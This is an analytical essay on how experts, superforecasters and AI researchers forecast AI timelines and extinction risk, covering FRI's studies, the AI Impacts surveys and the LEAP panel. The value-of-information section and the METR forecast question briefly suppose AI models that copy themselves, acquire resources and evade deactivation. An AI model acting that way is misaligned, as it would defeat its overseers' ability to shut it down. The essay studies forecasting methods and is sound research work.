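*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), FRI's report on its follow-up study, gives the tournament's final medians. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a broader category of catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months, so the eightfold gap on extinction was probably about as wide at the start.

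The teams' write-ups suggest that people had different starting points. One team attributed its disagreement about when broadly capable AI would arrive to two ways of projecting. Some members extended the trend of the past year or two, with its impressive new models, while others considered about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. The recent trend and the longer history are both real evidence as well as anchors.

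Some readers thought the tournament had not been a fair test. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for them to absorb those arguments. FRI designed its next study partly to test this.

### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023, FRI asked 22 people whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the world economy under $1 trillion a year or the population under a million. The format was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and work together to look for evidence that would change their minds.

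The organisers chose people because they disagreed. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended or approved them.

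The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and related work on AI risk, and attend three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views.

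| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

(One more sceptic's number went up, but only because it corrected a typo.)

How much the groups converged depends on the scale used to measure it. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. But a sceptic who doubles her estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% barely changes a gap measured in percentage points. In terms of odds, the concerned median fell from about 333 times the sceptical one to about 208 times. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling alike, the gap shrank by only about 8%.

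Fifteen of the 22 people revised their forecasts, but the sceptics' revisions went in both directions, so their median looks more stable than their individual forecasts were.

We also can't attribute all of the change to the discussions. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. There was no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the discussions, so we can't tell how far the concerned group's median forecast would have fallen anyway.

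### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the lasting disagreement: too little engagement or understanding, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

To test whether the two groups understood each other, Rosenberg and colleagues had participants list the best three arguments on each side. The concerned group correctly reported the sceptics' view that many things would have to go wrong together, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's worries about fast progress, commercial pressure to be careless, and the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (alignment). The researchers count this as moderate evidence that the disagreement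 did not come from a simple misunderstanding.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its opening claim, that survival would require many things to go right. The omission is odd, because the claim mirrors the sceptics' own main argument. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making it.

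### What would change your forecast?

People who disagree about 2100 might still agree on what to watch for before 2030. FRI calls an observation that would change someone's forecast a *crux*, and it developed a method called *conditional trees* for finding cruxes.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability a lot. An event could depend on an earlier one, as in "if that happens by 2030, what would you look for by 2050?", so the events formed a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if the event did or didn't happen.

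A question's *value of information* is how much learning the answer is expected to change a forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there's a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened.

Those numbers also settle what she should say if it doesn't. Her two possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely they are, have to average out to her present one, or she should change it now. Calling the missing forecast r,

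0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × r = 20%

so r is about 15.7%. The size of a change from an old forecast p to a new forecast q is

D = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With logarithms to base 10, moving from 20% to 28% scores 0.00797, and moving from 20% to 15.7% scores 0.00267. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of the question:

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

This value is hard to interpret alone, so FRI compares it with the value of a crystal ball that tells Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. If she gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, the crystal ball is worth about 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of what she could possibly learn, which is good by the study's standards.

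A question about a dramatic event can have a low value if forecasters think the event is unlikely. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at only 1%.

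McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the tree questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones, and among questions due by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative. This difference is less impressive than it sounds because nobody wrote the popular questions for this purpose. The best tree question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, but it was only 6.3% as informative as the crystal ball.

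### Why the next few years don't settle it

The adversarial collaboration generated about 250 ideas for cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising. The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together, but its effect was small.

Two participants with the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned, started at 0.2% and 22.9%. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so they disagree more than before. If it doesn't, Yael goes down to 19.4% and Blake hardly moves, which leaves a gap of 19.2 points. Their combined estimate of the chance that METR finds the abilities is about 22%. Weighting the two gaps by this estimate gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the original 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues put it at 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Most of the expected agreement would come from concerned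 people becoming less worried after a reassuring result, and little from sceptics becoming alarmed.

Different short-term expectations therefore explain little of the dispute, at least when each question is considered separately. The participants didn't estimate how they would respond to several surprises together, which might change their views much more.

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the best for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. But on average, learning the answer would leave the two groups further apart.

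### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed less when they considered a longer period and more kinds of disaster. A survey asked about AI causing extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
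| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of disaster for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned expect it this century if it comes at all, while the sceptics spread it over the millennium. (The sceptics' medians add up to almost 110%, because the median in each row can come from a different person, so the table is only a rough guide to any one sceptic's view.)

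Both the list of outcomes and the time allowed changed here. With the longer list but the same deadline of 2100, the concerned median is less than five times the sceptical one, compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe alone at the end of the study. In percentage points, though, the longer list widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the extra 900 years then narrow it to 10. Some of that agreement may also come from shared ignorance, since nobody has much evidence about the year 2700 and people who don't know what to say may give similar middling numbers.

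The difference in timing looks more solid. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that "powerful AI", which the survey defined as exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100. But the median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

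The sceptics explained this gap of centuries in several ways. Some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, where the last few difficulties have taken years. An AI's physical abilities, which it would need to control resources in the real world, could lag behind its mental ones. People might also decide against using powerful AI widely or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. The two groups had read the same description of a hypothetical system and agreed on when it would arrive, but they imagined it having very different effects.

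The fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, helps account for this. FRI describes the sceptics as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

One reader of FRI's summary doubted that this last difference has much to do with worldview. Someone who expects the future to break with the past needs several steps to explain why, while someone who expects no break can point to the historical record. On this view, the concerned group would reason like the sceptics in a dispute where the historical record supported them. FRI lists as an open question whether the difference would persist in other debates.

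### Why did so little move?

The simplest possibility is that participants had already thought the question through. The sceptics had been through the tournament, and many of the concerned worked on AI risk for a living, so their April 2023 forecasts were hardly first answers. If so, familiar arguments should have changed their forecasts little, and news or unfamiliar questions should have changed them more.

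Some evidence supports this. The news about AI policy did change people's answers. The participants also answered the METR question twice, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. The concerned group's median chance of a dangerous finding fell from 40% to 25%, and the risk that the median sceptic would assign after such a finding rose from 0.25% to 1%. The wording changed slightly between the two rounds, and the medians may not cover exactly the same people, so reflection may not explain all of the difference. But if Alexander is right that many people in the 2022 tournament were new to the arguments, they at least should have changed their answers, and the groups there didn't converge either.

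The arithmetic of probability also limits how many sceptics we should expect to become much more concerned. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for her entire 0.1%. Eleven open-minded sceptics at 0.1% should therefore have expected at most about one of them to reach 1%. By contrast, someone at 25% could consistently give up to a 76% chance of dropping to 1% or lower. None of the concerned participants ended below 2.4%, which is therefore the more informative result.

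Another possibility is that participants never discussed the assumptions behind their forecasts. They could then repeat each other's arguments, and even agree on a future fact, without agreeing on what it meant. Answers to a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 fit this explanation. Ten participants said such growth would make them think catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

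The participants did find and discuss many of these assumptions, including how fast the world changes and how far to trust theory, but they didn't give them up. Eight weeks of arguing about AI may not be a good way to change someone's mind about how history works.

The least flattering explanation is that people were defending positions they had already taken. The organisers had chosen them for those positions and sorted them into camps. The tournament rewarded people for persuading others, but those who gave way could gain only by making a more accurate forecast. People defending their positions would credit outside events rather than their opponents when they did move, and would trust their own side's judgement over the other's, and participants did both. One sceptic, given the alias Gus, said of the alignment researchers that "if they don't convince me now", he wasn't sure that a later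 change in their views should affect his.

That isn't necessarily stubbornness, because if you have looked at someone's reasons and found them weak, it makes sense to care less when they change their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that neither group had a clearly better record on questions due by mid-2025, so neither was obliged to defer to the other. Six concerned people also lowered their forecasts and none of them raised theirs, which is hard to explain as pure defensiveness.

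Small changes in belief aren't unique to disputes about AI either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars reported in about 34% of their answers that someone's beliefs had shifted. In 24% they reported no shift, and in 41% they said it was complicated. Those scholars had also thought hard about their theories and had reputations attached to them, so we can't tell from this comparison whether prior thought or reputation kept their beliefs from changing more.

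The data are fairly strong evidence against simple ignorance of the other side's case as the explanation. They can't distinguish a considered forecast from one that someone is merely defending, because neither changes when a familiar argument is repeated. FRI will have a better test in 2030, when most of the short-term questions are due to be resolved. The participants have already written down how much each answer should change their forecasts, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters then make those changes. Someone with a considered forecast should mostly do so, while someone defending a position is more likely to find a reason why the result doesn't count. Such reasons will be hard to judge, because seven years of other news could also justify departing from the planned changes.

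## The same capability in different words: the AI Impacts surveys

Participants in FRI's studies spent weeks on their forecasts. Some of the most widely quoted dates for human-level AI come from researchers who spent about 15 minutes on a questionnaire, so these dates are essentially first answers.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected these answers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her colleagues write to every researcher they can reach who recently published in a leading AI venue (two conferences at first, six venues since 2023). The invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team pays participants about $50. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team had test respondents think aloud to learn how people understood the questions.

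AI Impacts gives each respondent a random subset of the survey questions, so two people may get different wordings of what looks like the same question. Because the wording is assigned at random, a large gap between the groups must come from the questions rather than from differences between the people.

### Every task or every job

The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. They should also consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone would use them.

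The other question is about "full automation of labor". An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better than people and at lower cost, and labor is fully automated when this is true of all occupations. The instructions about juries and feasibility are the same.

In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. It gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it.

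The order of the two forecasts is stranger than the size of the gap between them. A job is made up of tasks. A surgeon's, for example, include reading scans, cutting, and talking to the family. If machines beat people at every task, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it 69 years later.

One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Perhaps those who answered about occupations were allowing for wars and collapses. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives enough points on the two curves for a rough check. The chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already a little over 50%. If disruption were the whole explanation, the chance d that it had held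 machines back by then would have to satisfy

(1 − d) × 50% = 20%

so d would be 60%. It's hard to believe that AI researchers expect a disaster on that scale within 30 years, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The earlier questions seem to matter more. Respondents first estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be replaced and estimate a date for it, before they are asked about all occupations. Someone who has just answered 2100 for judges can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations, so her own earlier answer anchors her response to the main question.

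People who get the HLMI question have no such preparation. An AI researcher who reads "every task" may think of benchmark tasks, where she has seen machines overtake people repeatedly, and forget the awkward ones. The word "occupation" is more likely to make her think of a particular person at work, who has to reassure patients and climb stairs. She may also start imagining who would hire the machine, despite instructions not to. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some people the occupation definition without the list of jobs.

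The 2116 date also matches few individual respondents' views. Adamczewski looked at the chances people's answers implied for full automation by 2080 or 2100, and found one cluster near zero and another near certainty. The average falls between them, as it does when a Delphi panel has settled into two camps.

### Naming a year or naming a chance

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, respondents name the years by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the *fixed-years* format, they state the chance that it will be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person gets the same format throughout.

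In the 2023 survey, forecasts for HLMI depended on the question's format, which wouldn't happen if people had a definite forecast in mind. The median respondent who was given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years. Among those who were given years and asked for probabilities, the median chance was only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until the 40-year question. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format.

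The same thing happens with more ordinary milestones. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those who named the year when the chance would reach 50% chose 2043 or earlier.

Insufficient adjustment could produce both results. People asked for a year may start from today and adjust too little, which gives an early date. If they are asked for a chance instead, they may start from zero and again adjust too little, and the low chance they give implies a late date. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 24 quantities, naming values and stating odds also led people to different beliefs.

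No one can say which format gives the more accurate date for HLMI until HLMI exists. AI Impacts combines the two, so its headline date of 2047 lies between their separate dates of about 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues concede that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question shift the answers this much, even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide.

### Questions about extinction

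Wording made less difference when AI Impacts asked about extinction. In 2023 it gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the general question, 5% for the one with a 100-year limit, and 10% for the one that specified people's inability to control AI as the cause.

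Even here the medians are in the wrong order, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But people like round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about control, and that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

The median for the general question then doubled to 10% in the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. Researchers' worry seems to have grown less than that, since the share who gave at least 10% across all three wordings rose only from about 47% to 51%.

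A bigger change of format can have a far bigger effect. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for extinction risks in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The graduates' answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents' 5% means a tiny probability, since those who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. That is a fair reply, although the people who have thought a lot about it may have been worried before they started.

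### From 2061 to 2042

| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's account of the edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses and removed those from people it had invited by mistake. The answers were over 18 months old when the edition was published, so no model released in 2025 or 2026 could have influenced them. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample.

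Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Whether researchers appear to have become more optimistic about progress therefore depends on the question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey in 2019 also gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence.

After that, both dates moved earlier. The change between 2022 and 2023 was too large to be plausibly explained by chance in sampling. Inviting people from four more venues didn't cause it either, since those who had published at the original two conferences held very similar views. Even the question format that produced later dates gave 34 years until HLMI in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

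ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. The researchers may have learned something from it about the pace of progress, or they may have kept reasoning in the same way from a different familiar system.

Sarma and colleagues raise a third possibility, that the new dates continue an old habit of predicting human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead. If people always give the same distance, the predicted date should get later as time passes. This partly happened with the survey's narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander calculated that the median milestone moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same distance.

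The forecast distance to HLMI shrank from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18, rather than staying constant. But 24 and 18 are within the range that Sarma and colleagues describe, so the habit might only now be starting to affect the forecasts. If respondents in a 2030 survey still put HLMI 18 years away, Sarma and colleagues' suspicion will look much stronger.

There is some evidence of learning in a question that doesn't ask for a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If a researcher has worked for T years and thinks her area has covered a fraction f of the distance, then at the same speed the rest will take

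T × (1 − f)/f

years. Ten years of work and a third of the distance would leave 20 years to go. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years people gave for HLMI when asked directly and nowhere near the 93 years for full automation. So the HLMI date at least fits what researchers say about progress in their own fields, although each of them was judging one area and human-level performance at everything is a good deal harder.

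The timing of the changes reflects less well on the forecasters. The HLMI forecast stayed at about 2060 for six years, while OpenAI built GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL-E. It then moved 13 years earlier within 14 months of the 2022 survey, and another five by the end of 2024. A forecaster who expects the next models to bring her date forward should bring it forward now, for the same reason that Alice's possible future forecasts had to average out to her present one. Three moves in the same direction don't prove much, especially since each survey had mostly new respondents, and progress may really have surprised everyone more than once. Still, this is what we would expect from people who learn from a system once they can use it but adjust too little for future ones.

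### Is there a belief to report?

Alexander thinks most respondents make up their answers on the spot. Many of them build computer vision programs or robot arms, and may never have asked when machines will outperform people at everything. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll, where more people supported "gays" serving in the military than "homosexuals". The choice of word could sway people who didn't already have a firm view.

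One of AI Impacts' own figures supports his argument. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues rightly cite this as evidence that enthusiasts didn't take over the survey, but it also means that over nine in ten respondents were estimating a date for something they hadn't thought about extensively. The 2022 respondents even predicted that AI would win at top-level poker in 2027, although an AI had already beaten champions in 2019.

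AI Impacts lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's limitations in its FAQ. It argues that its surveys measure this inconsistency, while others would hide it. A survey with a single wording would have produced either 2047 or 2116, and nobody would have known that a different wording gave the other date. Asking in several ways also keeps the quirks of one question from deciding the result.

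This defence works better for measuring the wording effect than for removing it. Adamczewski wants the headline result to combine the two questions, partly because readers otherwise choose whichever one suits them. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He weights the two questions equally, uses the median of people's forecasts instead of the mean, and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather people quoted that range than just the 50% date, 2073.

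That is fairer than quoting 2047 alone, but averaging the answers to two wordings helps only if the truth lies between them, just as with averaging one person's guesses. If machines outperform people at every task in 2045, averaging will have made a good forecast much worse. The average also depends on which questions AI Impacts happened to write. A third question, about every industry or every skill, would have given a different average, and we can't draw a fair sample of wordings because no complete list of them exists.

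Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". He replies that the purist would then also have to separate the two answer formats, which AI Impacts combines in its headline results. This shows that AI Impacts already averages over some framing effects, but not that the experts have a settled opinion.

The stronger reply to Alexander is that the answers aren't arbitrary. The fixed-years format gave later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the HLMI question has given earlier dates than the occupation question in all four surveys. Those patterns could just be consistent effects of wording on people with no opinion, but the dates also moved earlier under both definitions between 2022 and 2023, when the wording stayed the same. So the surveys are weaker evidence of when researchers expect human-level AI than of a shift toward expecting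 it sooner.

AI Impacts could learn more by showing the same people both questions. A researcher who answered 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs would have to change one of her dates or explain what a job involves besides tasks. Her revised answers might still be wrong, but she could give her reasons for them.

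## Choosing among described futures: the LEAP panel and economists' growth forecasts

Respondents who read the words "every task" have to imagine the AI system themselves. FRI now describes three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, each in several paragraphs, and asks people which one the world will most resemble. The longer descriptions should make people less likely to imagine quite different systems, but they also give everyone the same three anchors, all written by the organisers.

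### The same experts, month after month

FRI launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to send its members questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers might well consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as AI Impacts' respondents spend on theirs.

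One early answer shows how hard it is to correct for an anchor afterwards. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The survey had given the current share as 2%, but a newer version of the source paper implies about 4.1%. Given the newer figure, an expert who expected the share to grow ninefold would have answered 37%, while one who expected it to rise by 16 percentage points would have answered 20%. FRI doesn't know which way the experts reasoned, so it can't correct the 18%.

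### Three versions of 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios to economists as well. These are some of the abilities in each:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
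| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all of the jobs that take five days | Better than any freelance software engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if an AI system costs no more than a human professional did in 2025 and is about as reliable. Progress may be uneven, so respondents choose the scenario that fits best overall.

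### Is "slow" already fast?

Four days after FRI published its report on LEAP, Yarrow (2025) disputed this question on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Yarrow argued that even the slow scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence. In that scenario, AI resolves most customer complaints, plans a family holiday as well as a good travel agent, and writes a song as good as a major label's. Someone who expects AI to stall has no matching scenario to choose. Yarrow worried that a list starting at such a high level of capability could raise everyone's expectations.

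Other people read the same paragraphs very differently. Murphy and colleagues summarise the slow scenario as progress levelling off close to where it is now. Connacher Murphy, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, mentioned respondents who thought it had already come true, which another commenter, Toby Crisford, found hard to believe. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, thought most of the abilities it described were close to what AI could do in 2025. Yarrow later pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect household robots of roughly this kind until mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline.

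Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as having an ability. One reader may picture an impressive demonstration, and another a system that works every time for anyone who pays for it. FRI's definition requires reliability, but AI Impacts' experience suggests that people don't always follow such instructions.

Murphy's main defence was that respondents only have to choose the *best* match, so someone who expects no progress at all can choose "slow", the nearest of the three scenarios. This answers the complaint that pessimists have no suitable option well, but it doesn't deal with anchoring. By labelling a robot that loads the dishwasher as "slow" progress, the organisers tell respondents what they consider unremarkable for a five-year period. A respondent with no firm view could easily take the middle scenario as the normal case. The moderate scenario did get the most support,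 with an average of 49%, though the experts may simply have thought it the most likely.

Tereick argued that the answers were reassuring. The slow scenario got only 28%, so most experts can't have found it a wildly ambitious minimum. Yarrow replied that people could explain away any result this way. If the slow scenario had got 95%, they could have said that the experts had seen through the framing. Yarrow is right that researchers can't detect a framing effect by asking only one version of a question, as the AI Impacts surveys showed.

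Tereick also suggested a check that doesn't need a second version. If the scenarios had distorted people's views, their answers about the scenarios should conflict with their answers to LEAP's other questions, most of which ask for ordinary quantities. Yarrow looked into this briefly but found the two types of question hard to compare, and neither Yarrow nor Tereick took it further.

FRI could settle much of this by giving half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI in 2030 is much the same as in 2025. Anyone who thinks this fits best should otherwise have chosen "slow", so the new scenario should take support only from "slow". If "moderate" and "rapid" also lose support, the list is influencing people's answers. Murphy told the forum that LEAP includes tests of framing and that FRI would publish results from them.

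### What the 23% meant

The second dispute was about what a 23% figure measured. FRI originally announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But LEAP had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, so the figure was a forecast of the panel's opinion.

FRI asked in this way because no instrument measures whether AI progress has been "rapid", so an ordinary forecast would be hard to mark right or wrong. The panel's votes in 2030 will produce a definite number, which lets FRI reward people for accuracy.

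However, a share of votes isn't a probability. Yarrow gave the example of a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote. The pollster might think the candidate has a 70% or a 90% chance of winning, and we can't tell which from the 55%.

To see how far apart the two numbers can be, let p be the chance that the rapid scenario really will be the best match. Let s be the share of panellists who will choose it if it is the best match, and m the share who will choose it even though it isn't. The expected share of votes is then

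p·s + (1 − p)·m

Very different beliefs about the future all give an expected share of 23%:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is the best match (s) | Share choosing it if it isn't (m) | Chance that it is the best match (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 2% | 36% |

The share and the probability are the same in the first row, where every panellist correctly judges whether rapid progress has happened. Murphy continued to defend presenting the results as probabilities, provided that FRI added the words "best matches", but this defence requires agreement close to that in the first row. If people in 2025 couldn't agree on whether the slow scenario had already arrived, a unanimous panel in 2030 seems unlikely.

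Even in the first row, it isn't obvious what an expert should write down for "rapid". She thinks there's a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Her average expectation is 23%, but she thinks the most likely result is 0%, and she is sure it won't be 23%. Another expert, who is certain that the panel will split 28%, 49% and 23%, would also write 23% for "rapid", although she gives it no chance of getting the most votes.

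An FRI employee who had taken part as a forecaster admitted on the forum that he had misread the question as being about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He considered his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. If other panellists made the same mistake, the average of 23% combines answers to at least two different questions.

FRI accepted the criticism after another forum user, titotal, took it up. By 2 December 2025 it had changed the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Yarrow welcomed the change. The correction fixes the description of the result, but it doesn't show what probability the experts would have given, and the two sides never agreed on whether the slow scenario sets the bar too high.

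### Economists on a world of rapid progress

Karger and colleagues used the scenarios to ask how the American economy would fare if AI progress turned out to be slow, moderate or rapid. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their answers to compensate.

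The survey took experts eight hours on average, so these were not quick first answers. The team paid them $100 an hour and offered prizes for good explanations. When someone's forecasts contradicted each other, the team pointed this out and invited the person to revise them. The revisions made little difference to the overall results.

The average economist gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The AI specialists were only slightly more expectant, with 16.1% for rapid progress. Everyone then forecast average annual growth in GDP, the total output of the economy, for the late 2020s and the late 2040s. These are the medians:

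| | 2025–29, overall forecast | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall forecast | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% a year over the previous five years. Economists expect it to be about one percentage point higher if AI that beats people at most mental and physical tasks arrives by 2030. That extra point a year would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast. But no group's median is close to the 30% a year that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

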